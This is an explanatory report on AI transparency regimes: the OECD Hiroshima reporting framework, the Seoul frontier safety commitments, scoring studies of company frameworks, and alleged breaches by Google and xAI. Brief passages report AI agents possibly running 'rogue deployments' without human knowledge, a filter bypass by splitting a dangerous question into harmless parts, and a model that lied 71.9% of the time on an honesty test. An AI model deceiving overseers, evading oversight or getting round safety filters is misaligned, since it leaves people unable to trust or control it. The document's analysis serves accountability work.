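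The clearest gap was in labelling. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, most organisations tell users through their policies or product design that AI is involved. Far fewer put a technical signal in the content itself, such as a watermark or cryptographic signature. Announcing the paper, OECD (2025) described the use of these tools as limited "beyond some large firms".

A notice on a chatbot's screen informs only the person using the chatbot. If that person posts an image from the chatbot on social media, the notice doesn't go with it, so later viewers need a signal in the image file to know where the image came from. Companies have done more on notices, which the Code of Conduct only encourages, than on watermarks, probably because notices are easier to build than durable watermarks.

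The OECD's summaries don't quantify "most" or "limited", so it will be difficult to tell whether the gap narrows. They also describe several trends that a first round of reports cannot provide evidence for. For example, the OECD wrote that incident management was becoming "increasingly transparent", but it had no earlier reports for comparison and could at best repeat what companies wrote about their own progress.

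### Why the reports are hard to compare

When the OECD opened the scheme, it promised on its *G7 reporting framework* web page that the results would "facilitate transparency and comparability of risk mitigation measures". In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology published the most detailed outside study of whether the reports do this.

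The study drew on the first 24 reports, a survey with 110 responses, and interviews with people who had helped design the framework, members of civil society groups, and staff at major developers and deployers. Survey respondents included policymakers, researchers and companies that had not reported. Among those who gave their affiliation, researchers were the largest group.

The team recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers do not represent the AI industry as a whole. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but did not know it in detail. Awareness is probably lower among people outside these networks. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. According to the study, donations did not influence its findings.

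Of the 24 organisations, nine were Japanese and seven American. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. The group included developers of large models, telephone companies, consultancies and a South Korean school.

They also differed in what they reported on. Thirteen described practices across the whole organisation, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, and the rest took a mixed or different approach. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two suppliers, one that describes its company-wide ethics committee and one that describes how it tested a particular model. The hospital cannot tell which supplier tests more carefully, because only one has described testing a model.

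The reports ranged from 9 pages to 60 pages, the length of Microsoft's, with a median of about 18. Length is a poor guide to how much a report contains about advanced AI. TELUS Digital's report was the second longest, at 43 pages, but the company marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to outside pages, and about a third answered some questions by pointing to their own earlier answers. Some links added detail to a full answer, but others were given in place of an answer, so readers have to search a long document for the relevant passage.

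Links also make it harder to follow changes over time. OpenAI's report links to a dated version of the document that sets out how its models should behave, so readers can still find the text that applied in April 2025. Its link to the company's usage policies has no date, and OpenAI can change that page at any time. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer within the form, even if they have to copy text from elsewhere. In version 2.0, the OECD asks for links in several places, including the questions on public documentation, privacy policies and training data, so the problem may well continue.

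### Why heavily scrutinised developers may give less detail

Bogen and colleagues found signs that the companies building the most powerful models wrote less detailed reports than some other companies, despite having large policy teams and close scrutiny from journalists and regulators. Some developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, wrote at length about their governance but stayed vague about how their policies work in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers and relied on links. Large technology companies that sell to businesses tended to give fuller technical accounts.

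The study attributes this pattern to competition and exposure to regulation. A prominent developer has more to lose from a detailed answer, because a rival might copy the method and a regulator might later compare the answer with the company's conduct. It can also publish its test results in a system card and its thresholds in a safety framework, choosing the format and timing of each, and then use the Hiroshima report as an index to those documents. Bogen and colleagues say such companies curate transparency "through managed documentation ecosystems".

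Page counts fit this account only loosely. Anthropic's first report had 10 pages and the South Korean school's had 14, but OpenAI's had 30 and Google's had 28. The study does not list which companies showed which pattern, so outsiders cannot easily test the finding. Also, only a handful of foundation model developers took part.

A company that files a short report may also disclose a lot elsewhere. OpenAI's report links to a dozen system cards and similar documents, which cover the testing of particular models in more detail than a questionnaire could. Researchers who already follow OpenAI lose little if the company does not repeat this material. Readers whom the framework could help most, such as a small business comparing suppliers, lose more because they have neither the time nor the expertise to read a dozen technical documents from each supplier.

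### Claims without figures or dates

Bogen and colleagues found that most answers were too general to verify, even when they were longer than other companies' answers. Organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. For example, OpenAI reported that its GPT-4o testers spoke 45 languages between them, but not how many serious problems they found or how many it fixed before launch. The number of testers measures effort, and even a large team can miss a dangerous flaw.

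Most organisations also did not separate current practices from plans and trials. An organisation that says it "conducts" independent tests might have done so for every model or only once in a pilot project. This makes it harder for the OECD to remove a company from its brand page for false reporting, since the company can say it was describing a plan.

The form is partly to blame, because many version 1 questions began with "Does your organization", which encouraged companies to confirm that they had a policy and say no more. For instance, companies tended to mention their policies on privacy without explaining how they remove personal details from training data. When asked whether they use incident reports to find risks, OpenAI and NEC both answered only "yes". In version 2.0, the OECD improved this question by asking organisations to describe how they use such reports.

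The new form does less to get companies to report figures. Most questions have a field for the tools and metrics an organisation uses, but the OECD asks for their names, preferably from its own catalogue. A company can therefore name a benchmark without reporting how it scored.

Bogen and colleagues also want companies to state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was, when the audit took place and what it found. Readers could then trust those parts more without the OECD having to audit anyone. None of the version 2.0 questions on risk, security, transparency or governance requires this information.

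### Matching risks to safeguards

A company can disclose every safeguard it uses without explaining what the safeguards are for. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in the wider public record. The researchers, most of them at the research group MIT FutureTech, studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and looked for mentions of 24 kinds of AI risk. A language model did the first round of coding, and people checked every classification.

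Among the 100 largest companies, 32% did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk, compared with an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. Companies that acknowledged risks mostly named familiar ones, such as discrimination and fraud. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system will pursue goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample because they were not publicly traded.

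Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one measure to reduce AI risks, but they rarely said which specific risk a measure addressed. Saeri and colleagues argue that the Hiroshima questionnaire has the same gap. They credit version 2.0 with clearer questions, including some on AI agents and severe risks. But it does not, they point out, ask organisations which risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk, so a company could describe its whole risk management process without naming any risks.

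The wording of version 2.0 largely supports them. Under question 1A, organisations "may also describe", but don't have to, situations in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk and how their safeguards increase with a model's abilities. Larch, the imaginary developer, could tick the boxes for capability thresholds, outside red-teaming and monitoring after release, and write a general paragraph about how it sets thresholds. Its answers would be true, but readers would not learn that the unfiltered model could help with one step in making a pathogen, or that Larch relies on a filter to prevent this.

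Larch has good reason not to disclose the exact step, since that could help attackers. But Saeri and colleagues note that a company can acknowledge a risk without describing its defences, as American public companies already do for cybersecurity. Larch could write that its model poses a biological risk, that a filter is the main safeguard, and that testers tried to get round the filter before release. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, sets a precedent for this format by requiring organisations to list every control and justify including it or leaving it out.

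The study is limited because it relies mostly on documents gathered in January and February 2026, before version 2.0 existed, and judges the new form by its questions. Some companies may have volunteered more than the OECD asked for, though the record of the 100 largest companies makes it unlikely that most did.

### What flexibility achieves

Defenders of the framework reply that its loose format lets so many kinds of organisation take part. The OECD's *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency* supports voluntary reporting in general because it can change faster than binding rules as the technology develops. The paper also credits the framework with giving companies a common template and creating "a baseline of accountability". Participants told the OECD that they strongly opposed any ranking of reports, partly because it might penalise honest reporting.

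The argument about participation has some merit. A strict questionnaire written for OpenAI would make little sense for a school or a consultancy with fewer than ten employees. But Bogen and colleagues also heard that flexibility can discourage companies, because they must spend time deciding what to include and how to present it. Small firms have the least time to spare. More organisations have reported under the more structured version 2.0 than under version 1, which suggests that structure does not drive them away. However, the pledges that accompanied the launch of version 2.0 probably explain much of the increase.

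The claim that companies already provide comparable information is weaker. The OECD article likens Hiroshima reports to the standardised risk disclosures of large banks. Banks calculate their main figures under common rules, so an analyst can compare two banks. The Hiroshima reports contain no such figures, and the 24 organisations differed on whether to write about themselves or their models.

The other main defence is that reporting improves how a company works internally. Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications highlights the same benefit. This is plausible, because to answer the question on incidents, someone has to ask the security team what it records, the lawyers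 what they would release, and the managers who makes the decision. If nobody knows, the company has found a weakness it can fix.

Almost all the evidence for this benefit comes from organisations that chose to report and then described their own experience. Bogen and colleagues asked survey respondents that had filed whether the process had encouraged changes to internal policies, but their study does not give a count of the answers. The benefit also comes mainly from filling in the form. A company could do that and fix any problems it found without publishing the result, although a public deadline probably makes managers take the exercise more seriously.

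It is easier to justify letting organisations skip questions than letting them answer imprecisely. A small consultancy should be free to skip a question about training a model, but it could easily mark each practice it does report as in use, in testing or planned. In version 2.0, the OECD suggests this distinction for notices that tell people they are dealing with AI, but not for red-teaming or risk thresholds, where it would matter more.

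## What companies promised at the Seoul summit

In their Hiroshima reports, companies describe how they manage AI risks in general. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made a narrower promise to say in advance what level of risk they would refuse to accept. The idea grew out of a request the UK government had made eight months earlier.

### The company policies before Bletchley

In September 2023 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Six did so on 27 October, three days before the G7 leaders welcomed the Hiroshima Code. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Inflection AI had become the seventh by 9 November, when a minister gave Parliament an *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

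The companies were to cover nine areas. Many of the companies had already made promises in July 2023 on six of these, such as red-teaming and security. The most important addition was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides beforehand how much risk it will accept, which safeguards each level of risk requires, and how it will pause if those safeguards are not ready. The UK government published a guide to all nine areas on the same day, but did not require any particular combination of practices.

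*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, scored the first six companies on each of the 42 practices it counted in the guide. A policy earned two points if it clearly met a practice and one if it possibly did. Anthropic received 82% of the available points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

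These scores partly measure how well companies filled in their answers. Anthropic, for example, lost points because it seems to have misread a question about training data as one about users' data. The reviewers also gave every practice the same weight, so a company could make up for having no plan to pause by doing well on something less important.

Two of the gaps are more informative than the totals. Only Anthropic had published a policy on capability scaling. Google DeepMind was still preparing one, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's, which was unfinished. None of the six companies did particularly well on sharing information with governments.

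### From 16 signatories to 20

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, the co-hosts, the UK and South Korea, announced that 16 companies had agreed to the same set of commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists them. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

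Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Companies in China later made separate domestic safety commitments in similar language, including promises on red-teaming and on openness about what models can do. Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, bringing the total to 20. They were the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai and the American companies Nvidia and Magic, as MLex (2025) reported.

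Signing required little change from some companies. Anthropic had adopted a safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI that December, and Google DeepMind adopted one in the same month as the summit. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's head of global affairs, compared the commitments to the company's existing framework. The two governments were in effect asking the rest of the industry to copy its most prominent members, which probably made agreement easier to reach. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the result but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

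### The eight clauses

The only deadline is in the preamble, where each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. The original signatories had almost nine months to do so, and the last four companies to sign had three days. Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

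Under the text in AGORA, companies publish the framework "to demonstrate how they have achieved" safe and responsible development. A framework is mostly a plan, so it can't fully demonstrate this. A reader can learn from it what Larch, the imaginary developer, intends to do about its next model, but not whether Larch followed the plan with its last one.

The preamble also lets companies change their approach as the science develops, but they must then publish an update with their reasons. If Larch raised the level of risk it was willing to accept without publishing an update, it would break this promise even if the new level were defensible.

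The eight clauses come under three outcomes. The first outcome, on managing risk, takes up clauses I to V.

In **Clause I**, companies promise to assess the risks of a frontier model before they release it, but to do so before and during training only "as appropriate". They should consider what the model can do, how people might use or misuse it, and how well the safeguards work.

**Clause II** is about thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Companies should explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one. Anthropic's framework, for instance, had a threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

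The word "significantly" shows how hard it is to write a threshold that outsiders can apply. The UK government's 2023 guide suggested basing thresholds on testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Under the looser Seoul text, it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the text does not specify who should be able to do so. It also does not list the risks that a framework must cover. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, 27 countries at the summit promised to develop shared thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons. The companies' text left each company to set its own thresholds.

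**Clause III** requires companies to explain how they will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds. The safeguards include changes to a model's behaviour and strong security for the weights of unreleased models. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

**Clause IV** contains the most demanding promise. Companies will continue to develop and deploy a model only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risk that low. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its model meets them. Larch could conclude in good faith that its filter made its model safe enough, even if an outside tester with the same results would have stopped the release.

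The British guide had gone further on disclosure, recommending that a company tell its government when a model reached a risk threshold and again before release, once the safeguards were in place. None of the eight Seoul clauses includes either notification.

**Clause V** is a promise to keep investing in all of this, and to contribute to best practice and international standards.

The second outcome, on accountability, has only **clause VI**, which covers accountability inside the company. Under it, companies assign people and resources to carry out the first five clauses and keep their internal governance under review.

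The third outcome is transparency. **Clause VII** covers what companies disclose to the public and to trusted actors. Under **clause VIII**, they explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing a model's risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. Because of the words "if at all", a company could keep this promise by disclosing that no outsiders took part, though even that disclosure would be useful.

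### What clause VII allows companies to withhold

Under clause VII, companies may keep information from the public only "insofar as" disclosing it would cause certain kinds of harm. This wording supports partial disclosure. If one paragraph of Larch's risk assessment would help an attacker, Larch should remove that paragraph and publish the rest.

The exception is ambiguous. It covers disclosures that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive facts "to a degree disproportionate" to the benefit for society. The proportionality test may apply to both kinds of harm, in which case Larch has to weigh a security risk against the public benefit. Or it may apply only to commercial information, so that any increase in risk, however small, justifies secrecy. The first reading makes more sense, because disclosing almost any fact about a dangerous ability increases risk slightly, and a company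 that adopted the second reading could withhold nearly everything.

Under the commitments, companies "should still share" information they cannot publish with trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate". The United Kingdom helped to obtain the commitments, but it is not the home government of any signatory, unless London-based Google DeepMind is counted separately from Google. British officials therefore depend on companies choosing to treat them as trusted actors. This was already a problem when the companies signed. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico had reported in April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given the British testing institute the access to unreleased models that they had agreed to provide at Bletchley.

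Pistillo and Stix (2024) argue in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that the clause also needs to specify what companies should share and when. Both work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for developers. They point out that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024 but did not publish the system card until 8 August. OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments during that gap, and clause VII did not require it to publish the card sooner.

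### A test score, a bypass and a secret model

Clause VII works better for some kinds of information than for others.

The first example is a test score. If specialists answered 55% of the questions correctly on a private virology test and Larch's model, without its filter, answered 70%, publishing those scores would not help anyone make a pathogen. Publishing the questions might, and so might publishing the prompts that got the best answers out of the model. The UK government made the same distinction in 2023, when it suggested that companies publish summary results of dangerous-capability tests but not their detailed techniques for drawing out those capabilities. Publishing even the score carries some risk, since thieves can use it to identify which model is worth stealing. But without it, the public cannot compare the model with Larch's threshold, so clause VII should normally favour publication.

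Companies' own frameworks can give them more discretion to withhold information than clause VII does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which OpenAI promises to publish its capability evaluations and its reasons for releasing a model, but says it may redact or summarise them where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. The passage does not mention weighing the harm of disclosure against the benefit to society, as clause VII does.

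If a tester gets round Larch's filter by splitting a dangerous question into five harmless-looking ones, publishing the method would let anyone try it. Clause VII plainly allows Larch to keep the method secret, but Larch must still disclose that a tester beat the filter, how long this took, and whether the company has fixed the problem. Larch should give the method itself to the Canadian government and, ideally, to rival developers, whose filters may have the same weakness. The clause does not mention rival developers, so Larch would have to decide that they count as trusted actors.

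A company usually has less reason to keep a flaw secret after fixing it. Models whose weights anyone can download are an exception, because the developer cannot recall the copies and a published bypass would still work on them.

The hardest case is whether Larch must disclose that an unreleased model exists. Unreleased models clearly fall under the commitments, because clause I covers risks during training and clause III covers the security of unreleased weights. They also matter because a dangerous model can do harm if someone steals it or if it goes wrong inside the company. But Larch could describe how it assesses all its models without revealing that it had just trained a much stronger one, and it could fairly say that an announcement would expose its release plans to competitors. Clause VII suggests that Larch should at least tell the Canadian government, but the words "as appropriate"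 leave even that decision to Larch.

Companies can keep a model secret and still let the public learn about its risks. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to nonpublic information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings it published, including that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. The public thus learned something important about unreleased models from a trusted actor outside government.

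### Belfield's proposal for disclosure before training

The meaning of clause VII was still open six months after Seoul. The British institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, held a conference near San Francisco on 21–22 November 2024 for about 100 invited experts. In the call for papers, included in the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, the organisers asked what companies should share with the public, with select groups and only with governments.

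Belfield, who thanked participants in the conference for their comments, answered in January 2025 with a list of what companies could share before a major training run:

| Information | Why outsiders want it | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates of training | Testers and public services can prepare | Rivals could change their own release plans |
| Computing power | It shows whether a model will meet a legal threshold for extra scrutiny | It reveals costs |
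| Training data | Biological data, for example, may lead to dangerous biological abilities | Good data is a competitive advantage |
| Expected abilities and closeness to risk thresholds | Governments get a warning, and can later compare the forecast with the result | It tells rivals how good the model will be |
| Monitoring during training | Models can develop unexpected abilities | It may expose security weaknesses |
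| Location, owner, size and energy source of the computing cluster | Governments know who is training frontier models on their territory | It may help attackers and reveals costs |
| Security measures | Governments can judge the risk of theft and offer help | Details would help attackers |
| Who will test the model, with what time and resources | Outsiders can judge whether the testing will be serious | It might make the testers targets |

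The last item is the easiest to put into practice. Companies often name their testers in system cards already, and so few organisations do this work that naming them earlier would add little to the danger they face. It would also be simple to check, because anyone could compare the promise with the system card. For example, Larch might promise its testers eight weeks, and the card might later show that they had nine days.

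Some companies may object to the extra work. Belfield replies that they already have all this information and that writing it up would cost a small fraction of what they spend on a frontier training run. This is convincing about the cost but less so about the effort, because lawyers and security staff would have to clear every public statement, and plans often change during training.

Commercial secrecy is a harder objection. Belfield leaves open whether companies should publish facts about their data, expected abilities and clusters, just as with dates and computing power. The proposal is therefore much clearer about what to share than about whether the public should see it. With training data, a company may want to protect a dataset it paid for, but Belfield also notes the allegation that openness could reveal copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits. Either disclosure would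 be commercially sensitive, but fear of being sued is a poor reason to withhold information from the public.

Security is a better reason to share some details only with the home government, but Belfield doubts that keeping the location of clusters secret achieves much, because a one-gigawatt site is too large to be economical for anything but training and satellite images can show its power supply. This argument is weaker if a company has enough customer requests to keep such a site busy, but a building that uses as much electricity as a city is still hard to hide.

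Pistillo and Stix want governments to hear about dangerous capabilities before AI models develop them. They propose that companies report "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills that a dangerous capability requires, as soon as tests reveal them. For example, a model cannot plan to undermine human oversight until it can reason about being overseen. The EU's AI Act gives companies up to two weeks to notify regulators of a model with high-impact capabilities, which Pistillo and Stix consider too late. But many precursors are ordinary skills that every advanced model has, and a government notified of each one would struggle to spot the few that mattered.

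Information shared with governments could leak, and companies that learn of a rival's progress could cut corners on safety. Pistillo and Stix propose sending reports to government AI safety institutes, which do not compete with developers and mostly do not regulate them. Governments could classify the most sensitive reports, which would also exempt them from freedom-of-information requests. The EU's AI Office is both a technical body and a regulator, so Pistillo and Stix suggest separating the two functions or protecting companies that disclose in good faith.

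Classification protects information from attackers, but it also prevents the public from finding out whether a company shared anything. Clause VIII partly remedies this, because companies promise in it to explain what part governments play in their risk assessments. Larch could keep its report to the Canadian government secret and still announce when it was sent.

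## How far companies kept the Seoul promises

A company could break its Seoul promises by publishing no safety framework, by publishing one that leaves out what it promised to include, or by ignoring the framework it published. Anyone can spot a missing framework in a few minutes. Checking whether a company followed its framework is much harder because the relevant test results and decisions are usually kept private, so the evidence on this comes mostly from a handful of disputed cases.

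### Who published a framework

The 12 signatories that METR counted in December 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The number was still 12 in September 2026, when *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of these documents that could be found.

The other eight are 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. According to an older list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM published a summary of its existing AI governance practices and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR includes neither document in its count. Six companies broke the promise to publish if these documents are accepted, and eight if they are not.

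Nine of the 11 American signatories have a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. None of the three Chinese signatories has one.

The deadline was the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025. According to the dates in Zhu's collection, ten companies had published their frameworks by the end of the summit, five of them since 3 February. Nvidia followed on 17 February, ten days after it signed the commitments. xAI released a draft on the summit's opening day and a finished framework on 20 August.

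In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes xAI's draft as mostly placeholders and counts the company as six months late. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, an advocacy group whose Watchtower dashboard tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. The article includes no explanation from xAI for the delay.

### What the frameworks contain

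METR also recorded which common elements appear in each framework. Three of these are central to the Seoul text. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three, so by this measure six of the 20 signatories had published the core of what they promised.

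Cohere's framework is the furthest from the Seoul text, in which companies promised to focus on severe risks. Cohere concentrates instead on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", such as insecure code and discriminatory output. The company argues that research on whether AI could help with biological weapons is too immature to rely on. Its test for releasing a model is whether it shows no significant decline from earlier versions. This test may suit Cohere's business customers, but it does not set a threshold for intolerable risk.

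A framework can contain an element and still commit the company to very little. Six researchers at SaferAI tried to measure this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by scoring the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance.

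Each framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. It gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it covers the subject reasonably well but with important gaps, and 100% if the coverage is exemplary. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, with supporting quotations where it found any. The overall percentages are weighted averages of these scores.

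| Company | Overall score | Tells the public about its risks | Describes its governance | Shares information with governments and peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 75% | 90% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
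| xAI | 16% | 75% | 10% | 25% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Magic | 11% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 75% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 50% | 10% | 25% |

The median overall score is 18%. A company that copied its peers' best passage on each criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting what others already promise. G42's third place calls for caution because SaferAI helped write its framework.

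The 18% figure does not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, because many of the criteria cover things that companies never promised at Seoul, such as appointing an executive risk officer or expressing acceptable risk as a probability multiplied by a severity. A more relevant criterion is whether the company promises to halt work when it cannot meet its own safety standard. No company scored above 50% on this, and Google DeepMind scored 10%. METR credits Google DeepMind with conditions for halting both development and deployment, but SaferAI judged them too discretionary to score highly.

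The last three columns of the table show the study's transparency criteria. Microsoft did best at describing its governance because it explains how the framework fits into the company's wider controls and commits to regular reviews. Google DeepMind refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", so readers cannot tell who would decide to stop a release. OpenAI scored 75% on telling the public about risks because it promises to publish its evaluations and reasoning, while Naver and Nvidia scored 10%.

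These differences barely affect the overall ranking, because the three transparency criteria together make up 5% of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. That makes them worth 1.25 percentage points. A separate group of criteria on sharing test results is worth the same. In that group, all 12 companies scored zero on whether they promise to let outside testers write up their findings without interference.

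### One criterion, two companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have almost the same overall score, but their scores for sharing information with governments and other companies differ by 80 points. To score well on this criterion, a framework must specify what the company will share and with whom.

Anthropic scored 90% for version 2.2 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than the company's baseline safeguards. It also planned to share sensitive lists of worrying capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with organizations including government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. In both cases, an outsider can tell what information should go to whom.

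OpenAI's framework also mentions the US government and the Frontier Model Forum, but as sources of advice. OpenAI incorporates their feedback "where appropriate" and would consult American officials about stronger safeguards. SaferAI gave this 10% because the framework mentions the right organisations without committing OpenAI to telling them anything specific. After weighting, the 80-point gap makes a difference of about a third of a percentage point in the overall scores.

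Despite the 10% for its written commitment, OpenAI has shared non-public information with the government. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence of what 16 companies had done. It gave only OpenAI and Anthropic credit for such sharing, because both had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. But because OpenAI's written commitment is weak, it could end this cooperation without breaking its framework.

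### What public evidence misses

Fifteen companies made the White House promises in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company scored a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed in 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

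The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The body of the paper gives 22.9% for this average, but only the lower figure fits the company scores reported alongside it.)

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish proof of what they did. Suppose Larch, the imaginary developer, keeps its weights on isolated machines and monitors the only six employees with access for signs of theft. If Larch publishes none of this, it scores zero on weight security, the same as a company that leaves its weights on a shared drive. Larch may have a good reason not to publish, since describing its defences could help a thief.

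Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security. Some disclosure is evidently possible, and Larch could say that it monitors insiders without explaining how. This is a fair reply to companies that publish nothing, but a score of zero still isn't evidence of poor security.

Scores can also be too high. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that make no such products received the points automatically. And a company gets credit for describing an excellent policy whether or not its staff follow it.

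SaferAI's study has similar gaps and uses less evidence. It assessed only the companies' frameworks, because its researchers considered a framework a continuing commitment and a model card a description of what a company did once. Meta therefore finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Neither ranking is wrong, but SaferAI's scores alone are not enough to judge which company is more careful.

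### Alleged breaches

Individual cases can show more than scores do because they compare a specific promise with a specific release. But they are a biased sample, since critics can only find breaches that leave public traces.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. That August, about 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

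The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing a model card, and according to SaferAI, Google DeepMind's framework doesn't commit the company to publishing one at all. The parliamentarians' best argument therefore rests on the general promise to be transparent about how the company carries out its commitments. For three weeks, people used the model without being able to read what Google had tested. That is a poor way to keep the promise, but the wording is too loose to call it a clear breach.

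**Gemini 3 Deep Think.** Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had run further safety tests and that their results supported the launch.

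Gemini 3.1 Pro followed seven days later, and this time Google published a separate model card. Gallagher infers, plausibly but without proof, that the updated Deep Think was already running on this new model. Google's two answers are also hard to reconcile, because it would have had less need for further tests if the old ones had been enough. Still, the quoted promise is to evaluate, and Google says it did. If so, it followed its framework, but the public had no way of knowing that.

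In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its draft framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI adds that Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded limits in the draft, and that the final version, published the following month, omitted those limits.

Under its finished framework, xAI would deploy a system only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model's statements match what it believes. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding agents do.

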